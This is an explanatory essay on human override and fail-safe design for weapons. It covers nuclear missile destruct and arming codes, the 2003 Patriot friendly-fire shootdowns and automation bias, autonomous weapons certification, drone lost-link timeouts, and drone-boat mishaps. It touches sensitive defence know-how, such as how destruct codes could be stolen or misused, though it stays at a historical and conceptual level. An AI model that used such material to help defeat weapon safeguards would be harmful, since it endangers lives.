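Frankel treated guessing a code and stealing one as separate problems. To make guessing very unlikely to succeed, each missile would hold a random 32-bit number, of which there are about 4.3 billion, and accept a code only during a short window. An enemy who managed 100 tries would have about a one in 43 million chance of guessing the number. Against 1,000 missiles with different codes, the chance of guessing at least one would be about one in 43,000. This protection depends mainly on the limit on tries, since a computer with unlimited tries would soon find the number.

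The missile field and the control centre would also have to share new codes without revealing them. Frankel's method combines each new code with a secret random key of the same length, which both places already hold. Matching digits give 1 and differing digits give 0. With code 011010 and key 110110, the message is 010011. Combining the message with the key in the same way gives back 011010. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, provided nobody reuses the key.

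These safeguards would not help if a spy stole the codes. Frankel proposed storing the codes in several places and splitting each one so that no centre held a complete code. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear there was no risk at all, but Frankel conceded that these measures could not reduce the risk to zero.

His answer was a second code that permanently switches off the destruct mechanism. The mechanism would stay on in peacetime and in a crisis, when a mistaken launch matters most. The control centre would send this "disable code", before or after launch, once the president had made an irrevocable decision to attack. A stolen destruct code would then be useless, and nobody could switch the mechanism back on remotely.

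This is a good answer to the fear that Schlosser describes, but it moves some of the risk to the disable code. An enemy who stole the code would gain little, since using it would only return the missiles to their present condition. But a rogue officer could use it to make an unauthorised launch unstoppable, which is why Frankel suggested keeping it high in the chain of command. Commanders could send the code before launch if they had time, but after launch its delivery would depend on satellites that an enemy might already have attacked.

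The disable code is least useful in a *launch on warning*, when a country fires because its sensors indicate an incoming attack. Frankel thought that a destruct command could give leaders about 20 more minutes to discover a false alarm. But they would have to leave the mechanism on during that time, so anyone who had stolen the destruct codes could destroy the missiles. He also acknowledged the objection that leaders who believed they could stop the missiles might launch them more readily as a bluff.

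### Codes that arm and codes that stop

The United States had already put codes on many of its nuclear weapons, but for the opposite purpose. A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right number. The locks date from the 1960s, after American inspectors at allied airfields in Europe found a foreign pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with working American bombs, guarded by one 18-year-old American with a carbine. With locks on the bombs, the pilot could still fly away with them but could not detonate them.

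These locks also limit guessing. Nuclear Weapon Archive lists six-digit versions that lock up after a limited number of wrong tries. Six digits give a million possible codes, so if a lock allowed ten tries, a thief would have one chance in 100,000. A lockout leaves a bomb safe, but it would be riskier on a missile's destruct receiver, because false codes sent by radio could use up the tries before a genuine order arrived.

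According to a well-known story, the launch code for American missiles was once 00000000. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin objected in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that the story confuses permissive action links with other systems for controlling the use of weapons. In either kind of system, a code protects only against people who do not know it, so a code known to everyone on the base would provide no protection there.

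Codes do not protect against accidents such as fires, so designers also use *strong links* and *weak links*. A strong link is a switch that keeps electricity away from the detonators unless it receives a very specific signal. A weak link is a part the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor, that fails permanently in conditions like a fire. It should fail before the heat can damage the strong link, leaving the bomb unable to detonate.

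Modern American designs use two strong links. One closes only after a coded input from the operator, and the other only after the motion of a real flight to the target. If each has at most a one in 1,000 chance of closing by accident and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both close by accident is at most one in a million, which is the design goal for accidents.

A missed message has opposite effects on a weapon that needs a code to arm and one that needs a code to stop:

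| What happens | Weapon that needs a code to arm | Weapon that needs a code to stop |
|---|---|---|
| No message gets through | It stays safe, but its owner cannot use it | It continues to its target |
| An enemy steals the code | The enemy still has to get hold of the weapon | The enemy may be able to destroy it by radio |
| The owner loses the code | The weapon is useless until someone resets the lock | Nobody can stop a mistaken launch |

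The code that arms the weapon is safer in every row of the table, but it works only before the attack begins, so it cannot help when an authorised launch turns out to be a mistake. A military that expects to lose contact in a war may also find it unacceptable for that loss to disable its weapons. The US Navy had no permissive action links on its weapons at sea in 1990. Submarines are hard to reach by radio, and a crew that needed a code but could not receive it would be unable to fire.

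Frankel found that retired submarine commanders firmly opposed such locks. They also disliked destruct commands, mainly because the extra equipment might make the missiles less reliable, but they somewhat preferred them to locks. A destruct command would leave the decision to fire with the commander and let someone else reverse it afterwards. Frankel admitted that locks would be much cheaper.

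## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the human at the override

Stopping a weapon is a harder choice for an air defence crew in a war than for a safety officer on a test range. The officer loses little more than the missile by destroying one that strays, but a crew that holds fire may let an enemy missile through. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people had ways to stop American Patriot batteries from attacking two friendly jets but did not use them. The batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard the two jets.

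### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers watch radar screens. A computer classifies each object the radar detects, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on a radar's signal. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise firing, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, according to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

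Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army left the war confident in the system. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode, but the warning had no effect.

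### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

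The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq had.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They could not see the wider air traffic that might have explained the symbol.

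The simplest way to prevent the shootdown was to wait. The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board also estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, which might have been enough time to ask the neighbouring battery. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds, which is barely enough to read the display. The two figures may measure different intervals.

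Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had practised recognising generic threats, but not spotting false alarms. Waiting also looked dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile would have hit their radar. The American investigation found no negligence and nobody was disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

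### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode, apparently because they wanted a second check before any launch. A battery could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready, so the override was effectively on by default.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion's command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. Each report made the other units more confident, according to the official summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

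In Hawley's account, the error instead began when electromagnetic interference created a track where there was no missile, and the interceptor, searching for a target with its own seeker, found the F/A-18. In both accounts, the missile the soldiers saw did not exist.

The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. A single order had both allowed the launchers to fire and begun the attack. Two separate orders, like the Arm and Terminate commands on a test range, would have given the director a chance to notice the mistake.

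The operators could have opened a display tab to check whether the object was flying at missile or aircraft speed. Unnamed Army sources told a Texas television reporter that the interceptors launched before anyone had checked (Riggs 2004, *Blue On Blue*). An operator could still have aborted the interceptors in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not ending the engagement, but Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. US Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

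About 100 miles to the south, another battery held its fire. Riggs's sources said the second F/A-18 also turned into a missile symbol on that battery's screen, and the officers there had orders to launch. They were further from the apparent threat, so they had time to examine the flight data. The next day, the battery that had shot down the F/A-18 saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system.

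The battalion's data recorders were not working, so nobody can check these accounts against recordings. If the accounts are right, people used the override well at least twice. Such successes are easy to miss because they leave no wreckage to investigate. Before the invasion, Riggs himself saw a contractor burst into a command post shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They told him they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18.

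### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all of them, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a very accurate classifier could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it recognises every missile and mistakes just one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile:

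False alarms = 41,000 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 10

Share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 10) ≈ 47%

This classifier would correctly classify 99.975% of friendly flights, but if a crew fired at every alarm, more than half of its shots would be at friendly aircraft.

In the war, two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft. That is 18% of engagements but only one in 20,500 sorties, so the system can look excellent or terrible depending on the denominator. A crew deciding whether to fire needs the rate per engagement. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, which suggests that crews held fire on nearly all of them.

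The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war. If an enemy fires 100 missiles in a few minutes while friendly aircraft stay away, almost every alarm is real and people die when crews hesitate. Hawley also accepts that such an attack requires a high degree of automation. Crews therefore need to know which situation they are in, and they cannot determine that from one symbol on a screen.

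### What changed afterwards

As the quickest remedy after the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This made another friendly-fire accident less likely, but a ballistic missile could arrive before the Air Force gave approval. Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

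The Army also developed new software, called Post-Deployment Build 6, and added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion's command post. The center's larger team was meant to have a better view of the air battle than two soldiers in a truck. When the Army tested both, Hawley's team saw frequent friendly-fire errors like those of 2003. The soldiers had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. The Army's own evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than Army training provided, but the request to release it mostly did not address these problems.

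Instructors now cover incidents like those of 2003 and teach operators to question the computer's classification. But Hawley found that by 2017 training was not much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes recurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script.

The British concentrated on helping Patriot crews recognise friendly aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check of each aircraft after take-off. These steps would help even if the Patriot operator did not use the override.

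### When the order does not stop the weapon

Patriot crews could stop an attack if they realised in time that it was a mistake. In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, South Africa, fired out of control during a training exercise and killed nine soldiers. The people near it knew it should stop, but the difficulty was physically stopping it. Accounts of the cause conflict. Early press reports suggested a computer fault, while the defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure.

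If the ministry was right, a stop command to the gun's computer might have done nothing. A dependable stop for such a gun would have to cut its firing circuit, ammunition feed or drive power without using the part that had failed. It would also have to work quickly, because a gun firing 15 rounds a second would fire 30 in the two seconds a soldier might need to reach the switch.

A stop order can also fail because it has to pass through other people. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that in December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing another. The two aviators in the destroyed jet ejected. The ship had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an anti-ship cruise missile. The people in the air knew what was wrong but had no control over the ship's weapons. Somebody called over a voice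 circuit, "Stop shooting at us," according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reported that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

### How people treat a machine's advice

A Patriot crew's trust in the display looks like automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how this bias depends on what people know about AI. In their preregistered experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries performed an identification task with decision aids described as human or AI, and as more or less competent.

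People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. The difficulty of the task and the description of the aid's competence also affected people's choices.

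This finding suggests that a short training course could move a cautious beginner to the part of the curve where trust is highest. However, the participants were members of the public, and their errors in the experiment could not kill anyone. Patriot crews believed that their own lives were at risk, and their commanders praised the system.

In a more recent experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people can also trust machines too little. Participants who checked facts online with the help of AI predictions gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. But they also put less effort into their own checks when the AI was confident. A supervisor can therefore reject a machine's correct judgment, or miss its mistake by not checking carefully.

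For their fact-checking task, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This policy makes sense if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, but on a battlefield it could automate the worst mistakes. According to Riggs's sources, the F/A-18 appeared as a highly credible missile, unlike any false track the crew had seen. An enemy could also look for ways to make a classifier confidently wrong.

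### The human as fail-safe, and the case for certification

Scharre calls the need for a person to approve each attack a "natural fail-safe", because it can keep one mistake from becoming many. In his view, control over an autonomous weapon depends on predicting what it will do and correcting it when the prediction is wrong. Better testing improves the predictions, but a complex system will eventually fail in a way nobody foresaw. He accepts that people make mistakes too, and recommends combining human flexibility with the speed and reliability of machines.

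Even an unreliable person can greatly limit the damage. Suppose a faulty battery has enough interceptors for eight attacks, and every target it selects is friendly. Without supervision it makes eight wrong attacks. If an operator has a 50% chance of stopping it after each attack, the expected number is about two:

1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁷ ≈ 1.99

The calculation assumes that the operator gets a new chance to notice the error each time. On 2 April the screens indicated that the interceptors had destroyed a ballistic missile, and the crews celebrated. They would have had little reason to hold fire if another false missile had appeared a minute later. Even an operator who noticed the error after the first shootdown would be too late to save that aircraft.

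Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, doubts that a person under such pressure has meaningful control. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she notes that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. Time pressure also makes people overlook relevant evidence. In 1994 American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. A crew member on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the pilots did not know. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

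More recent cases also show that putting a person in charge does not guarantee correct identification. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces apparently shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived. US Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Later reports, described in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles, in which case the error may have been its pilot's.

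Cummings would put human judgment earlier, in two layers of certification. In the first, a senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. In the second, the makers and the military would have to prove by rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people do. She thought Tomahawk cruise missiles already met this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, but weapons that used machine learning to find moving targets did not. She argued that if such weapons ever became better than people, armed forces would be obliged to use them.

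Her proposal depends on tests that, as she acknowledged, engineers did not yet know how to design. Operational tests of Patriot before 2003 had already revealed that it misclassified objects, Hawley reports, but developers did not fully address the problem and operators' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested whether they could. Certification would have helped only if the testers had examined the crew and the computer together, in crowded airspace, and had been able to block the system's deployment.

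Scharre and Cummings are partly answering different questions. Certification can make the first wrong attack less likely, while an override may prevent the next one. Certification cannot account for later changes, such as a ceasefire or a target that is no longer legitimate. Cummings has the stronger case when people have only seconds to intervene, and Scharre when a weapon can attack repeatedly over hours.

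In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former Ranger platoon leader Ray Ramos recounts authorising fire in Afghanistan in 2009 that wounded two soldiers on his own side. He thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he still opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer people's intentions. He allows that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude.

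### What a usable override needs

To use an override, an operator needs enough time to check before the weapon fires. If a check takes 20 seconds and the weapon fires after 10, the operator does not really supervise it, regardless of what is in the manual. Hawley observes that officials have treated "positive human control" as little more than having someone present at the console. Keeping the weapon on hold by default can provide more time, but only if the people it protects can survive the delay. Otherwise commanders should plan as though nobody can intervene, and limit where and when they switch the weapon on.

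The operator also needs information that is independent of the machine's error. The two batteries and the command centre seemed to confirm one another on 2 April, but all three were interpreting similar radar data with similar software. Flight plans, a working IFF reply or a view from a radar aircraft would have been better evidence. The Defense Science Board found that the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships were not good enough to provide a shared picture. But more sources do not guarantee safety. Before Ramos gave his order, his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted enemy radio messages had all pointed to the same wrong conclusion.

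Training has to include false alarms that are hard to recognise. Riggs reported that a contractor's trainer in Kuwait told soldiers he could not make the Patriot system reproduce its false missile tracks for practice. Operators also lose skill when a machine automates most of their work. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate the shootdowns, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert under those conditions. Shorter shifts and surprise drills might help, but the system should not be designed to depend on constant vigilance.

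Finally, the person who sees the problem must have authority to stop the attack, even against an order to fire. The officers who reportedly spared the second F/A-18 had been ordered to fire but waited. Armed forces can require a superior's approval to open fire while letting any member of the crew stop an attack. Impostors would have less opportunity to exploit this than a remote stop command, because the crew are already inside the control station. But a crew that holds fire against a real missile may die along with the troops it is protecting, so commanders have to decide before the battle how much doubt justifies waiting.

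## Drones and drone boats that lose their control link

The pilot of an armed drone may be on another continent. An order to stop the drone has to travel by radio, often through a satellite, so nobody can override it while the link is down. Hills, storms, faulty equipment and operators' mistakes can all interrupt the link, even when no enemy is jamming it. The drone's owners therefore have to decide before launch what it will do on its own if the link fails, which engineers call its *lost-link behaviour*.

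### What happens when the messages stop

A control link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the drone, and a downlink, which carries video, position and engine readings back to the crew. If only the uplink fails, the crew can watch the drone but cannot steer it. If only the downlink fails, commands may still reach the drone, but the crew cannot see their effect. AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, reported that an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, lost its downlink during take-off in June 2021 and crashed before it left the ground.

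The drone detects a lost uplink with a timer. Every valid heartbeat message from the ground resets the timer, and if the timer reaches a set limit, the *timeout*, the onboard computer treats the link as lost. Only messages that pass authentication should reset it, because a strong signal may be noise or somebody else's traffic. The timer does not detect a lost downlink, because heartbeats can keep arriving after the ground station has stopped receiving the drone's data. Each heartbeat therefore has to confirm which data the ground station last received.

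The usual sequence then runs from the mildest step to the most drastic, though few drones use every step:

1. The drone holds its course for some seconds in case the link returns.
2. It climbs or circles to improve reception.
3. It flies a route loaded before launch to a place where a ground station can reach it directly.
4. It lands by itself, if it can.
5. If it cannot reach a landing place, it crashes or destroys itself somewhere harmless.

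Climbing helps because the Earth's curve blocks radio signals. Over flat ground or water, the range in kilometres between two antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ (in metres) is roughly:

range ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A ground station with a 10-metre mast has a radio link range of about 54 kilometres to a drone flying at 100 metres, and about 95 kilometres to one at 400 metres. The range to a drone boat with an antenna two metres above the water is only about 19 kilometres. The boat cannot climb to extend this range, so it needs a satellite or a relay aircraft to stay in contact farther out.

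The manufacturer builds the lost-link routine, but the crew or mission planners normally enter the route, heights and landing place before launch. These details vary by drone and mission. For flights in US civil airspace, operators have agreed them with the FAA case by case. The crew may have to update them in flight, because a route that was clear at take-off may cross the path of other aircraft six hours later.

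Some drones broadcast a warning when they lose their control link. On 9 April 2026 a US Navy MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, broadcast 7400, the code for a lost link, over the Persian Gulf. It descended from 52,000 feet to 9,500 in just under 15 minutes and vanished from flight-tracking sites, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Navy MQ-4C Triton suffers Class A mishap* reported that it was unclear whether enemy fire or a mechanical problem had brought the drone down. If either had damaged the Triton's power supply or controls, it could have disabled both the link and the drone's programmed response to losing it.

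### How long to wait

Designers have to choose the timeout without knowing how long any particular gap will last. Suppose a drone's link drops out 200 times over a series of flights, for two seconds on average. Suppose too that the lengths of the gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones increasingly rare. The chance that a gap outlasts a timeout of T seconds is then:

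P(gap > T) = e^(−T/2)

The chance that a gap outlasts a 10-second timeout is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. On average, about 1.3 of the 200 gaps would trigger the safe state when the link was about to return, and the chance of at least one such false trip is 74%. A 20-second timeout cuts the expected number to about 0.01, but a drone flying at 50 metres per second would travel 1,000 metres before reacting, instead of 500.

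Designers can also work backwards from the number of false trips they will accept. For an average of 0.1 in 200 gaps:

T = 2 × ln(200 / 0.1) ≈ 15.2 seconds

The drone would cover 760 metres in that time. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution, a longer wait looks well worthwhile, since every two extra seconds add 100 metres to the flight and remove nearly two thirds of the remaining false trips. But real gaps probably have several causes, and a drone that flies behind a ridge loses contact for much longer than one that banks and points its antenna the wrong way.

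Suppose that one gap in 20 comes from a ridge and lasts 20 seconds on average, while the others average just over one second. The overall average is still two seconds, but the result is very different:

| Timeout | Distance covered at 50 m/s | False trips in 200 gaps, single exponential distribution | False trips in 200 gaps, one in 20 caused by a ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 500 m | 1.3 | 6.1 |
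| 20 seconds | 1,000 m | 0.01 | 3.7 |

Doubling the timeout now removes fewer than half of the false trips. Engineers therefore need recordings of real gaps over the terrain where the drone will fly, not just their average length. Even good recordings are little help in predicting deliberate jamming, because the enemy decides how long the gap lasts.

Designers can make the response gradual by using several timeouts instead of one. A drone might break off an attack after three seconds without a signal, but turn for home only after 20. In the first example, about 45 of the 200 gaps would last longer than three seconds, but each would cause only a short pause. Self-destruction needs a far longer timeout because it is irreversible.

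### Two aircraft that did not turn back

A timeout starts the fallback but does not guarantee that it will work. On 13 September 2009, an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding to its crew. It stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, and a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down, according to U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009). The Reaper hit a mountainside in the remote north, and no civilian injuries were reported.

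The proactive measures consisted of an F-15E fighter firing a missile at the Reaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) reports that controllers in the United States had repeatedly tried to regain control while the Reaper flew towards Tajikistan. Commanders sent the fighter from Bagram, the main American air base, as a last resort. The U.S. Air Force announced an investigation in *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* but gave no reason for the loss of control.

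Holding a steady course is a reasonable way to wait for a link to return, but this Reaper was approaching a border, so its commanders had limited time to act. Shooting it down with a missile did not depend on any equipment aboard the drone, but it required an armed fighter within reach and empty ground below. Over a city, shooting down an armed drone might be worse than letting it fly on.

In the other case, on 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds, lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. Its software should have brought it straight back to land. "That did not happen as planned," a Navy spokesman told The New York Times, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

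Instead, the Fire Scout flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. A Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that it was still about 40 miles from the city. Commanders considered shooting it down, according to AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010).

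The operators needed about 30 minutes to regain control, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course*. FlightGlobal reported that they switched to another ground control station and then landed the helicopter safely. The second station was only a partly independent backup, because it could bypass a fault in the first station but not a failure of the helicopter's own receiver.

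The Navy found a software anomaly that had allowed the Fire Scout helicopter to depart from its programmed routine. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) attributed this to a software error combined with an action by a user. If so, the helicopter might have passed a simple test in which engineers switched off the radio, because the error would appear only after that action. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights while it dealt with the problem.

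Fallback software gets much less practice than mission software, which runs on every flight. Fortunately, engineers can test it cheaply by cutting the link on purpose over an empty range. The formula used earlier for missile destruct systems gives the number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that a return routine works at least 99% of the time, engineers need 299 successful returns in a row:

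n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

Tests of the lost-link routine should cover difficult conditions, such as a change of ground station, a half-entered route or a link that keeps dropping and returning. A routine that has brought a drone back safely 299 times from level flight may still fail the first time the link drops during take-off.

### A fallback at the wrong moment

The right response to a lost link also changes during a flight. A drone still rolling down the runway should probably cut its engine and brake, but one that has just left the ground should keep climbing. One close to a border may have to turn away before it waits for the link to return.

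A Reaper accident in August 2023 shows how little time a crew can have to take back control when a lost link returns. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, the drone lost its uplink just as it touched down, and it automatically took off again to go around for another landing attempt. The uplink then returned, but the pilot had not carried out the go-around procedure, and the sensor operator had not checked the throttle and pitch settings. The drone lost speed and stalled four seconds after the uplink returned.

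Seventeen seconds after lift-off, the Reaper's pilot pushed the throttle fully forward and pulled the nose up steeply, which made the stall worse. The aircraft hit the runway four seconds later. Investigators blamed both the lost uplink and the crew's errors.

The automatic go-around got the drone off the ground, but trouble came when people took over again, as on Air France Flight 447. Designers could make the drone keep flying itself after the link returns until the crew has matched the controls to the drone's speed and angle and confirmed that they are ready to take over. This would delay the override, so an order to hold fire should still take effect at once.

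### Boats that stop in the water

A boat seems to have an easier safe state than an aircraft, because it floats when its engine stops. According to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025 when boats in the exercise rejected commands and automatically idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. More than a dozen boats shut down, according to Keegan, in *WSJ*.

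The boats used Lattice, control software made by Anduril, which also makes the Altius drone. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and checked. They also wrote that company representatives had misguided the military.

Anduril accused its critics of picking out a few failures from thousands of tests a year. It said that large exercises, which combine systems built on different assumptions, are the right place for faults to appear, and that it fixed this one before testing resumed, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The later fix does not answer the sailors' complaint, which was about the danger to people during the test, although it is certainly better to find such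 a fault off California than in a war.

The danger came from many boats stopping at once, in the dark, near other vessels. Idling may have been the right response for each boat on its own, if it had received commands it could not use. Small drone boats are hard to detect. After a multinational exercise in 2025, Rear Admiral Carlos Sardiello said their very low signature created a possible conflict with conventional ships, Janes reported. A stopped boat could switch on warning lights and broadcast its position, as a crewed ship does when it cannot manoeuvre, but in a war the lights would also help the enemy find it.

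Two months later, during a July 2025 test off California, a stopped boat did cause a collision. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Nobody was aboard either boat. Reuters obtained video of the accident, according to its story *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), republished by Station HYPO. The Maritime Executive thought it was the first high-profile accident of its kind (*New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California*, 2025).

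A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that human error and software failures had caused this accident and an earlier one. The failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. A drone boat can therefore lose its control link even when its radio works, if the computer that chooses the course loses contact with the one that runs the engine. Each computer needs to receive a regular signal, or heartbeat, from the other so that it can detect a lost connection. Nearby boats also need to be able to detect when a boat has stopped as its safe state, because it may be in their path.

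### The towed boat

The earlier accident began when a command got through by mistake. On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing several drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. The drones were 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs) made by BlackSea Technologies. Their engines were in neutral, and their autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea.

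The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). One drone, running software from the defence contractor L3Harris, suddenly switched into autonomous mode, which required it to keep 80 metres away from every other object. It was still tied to the boat towing it. The drone sped off, swerved from side to side at the end of the line and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water.

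The drone then turned and sped back towards the overturned boat, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third towboat pulled the man out. He was not seriously injured. The incident lasted about three minutes.

The 80-metre rule was itself a safety measure and made sense in open water, but a boat on a shorter towline could not obey it, however hard it ran its engine. The software apparently did not account for the towline. A distance rule should therefore specify what the boat does when it cannot keep that distance, such as stopping the engine.

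According to the safety investigation that Manson describes, an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the lock on autonomous mode. The Navy also blamed an "inadvertent command" in a preliminary account quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, but did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a malfunction had produced it. L3Harris said the operator was not one of its employees. If an authorised operator sent the message, as Manson reports, authentication could not have prevented the accident.

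The captain of the towboat, who was in the most danger, had no way to take control of the drone. Engineers later added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. The button is a good remedy for this accident because a radio message cannot press it, but a captain in the water could not press it either. A cord that cuts the engine when pulled, like the one many speedboat drivers clip to themselves, could help if it ran along the towline to the towboat.

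A drone boat's engine cut-off should act directly on the engine, without passing through the autonomy software. Destruct receivers on test missiles are similarly independent, with their own batteries and wiring. Anyone near the boat in a harbour should be able to use the cut-off, and the crew could remove or lock it before sending the boat towards an enemy.

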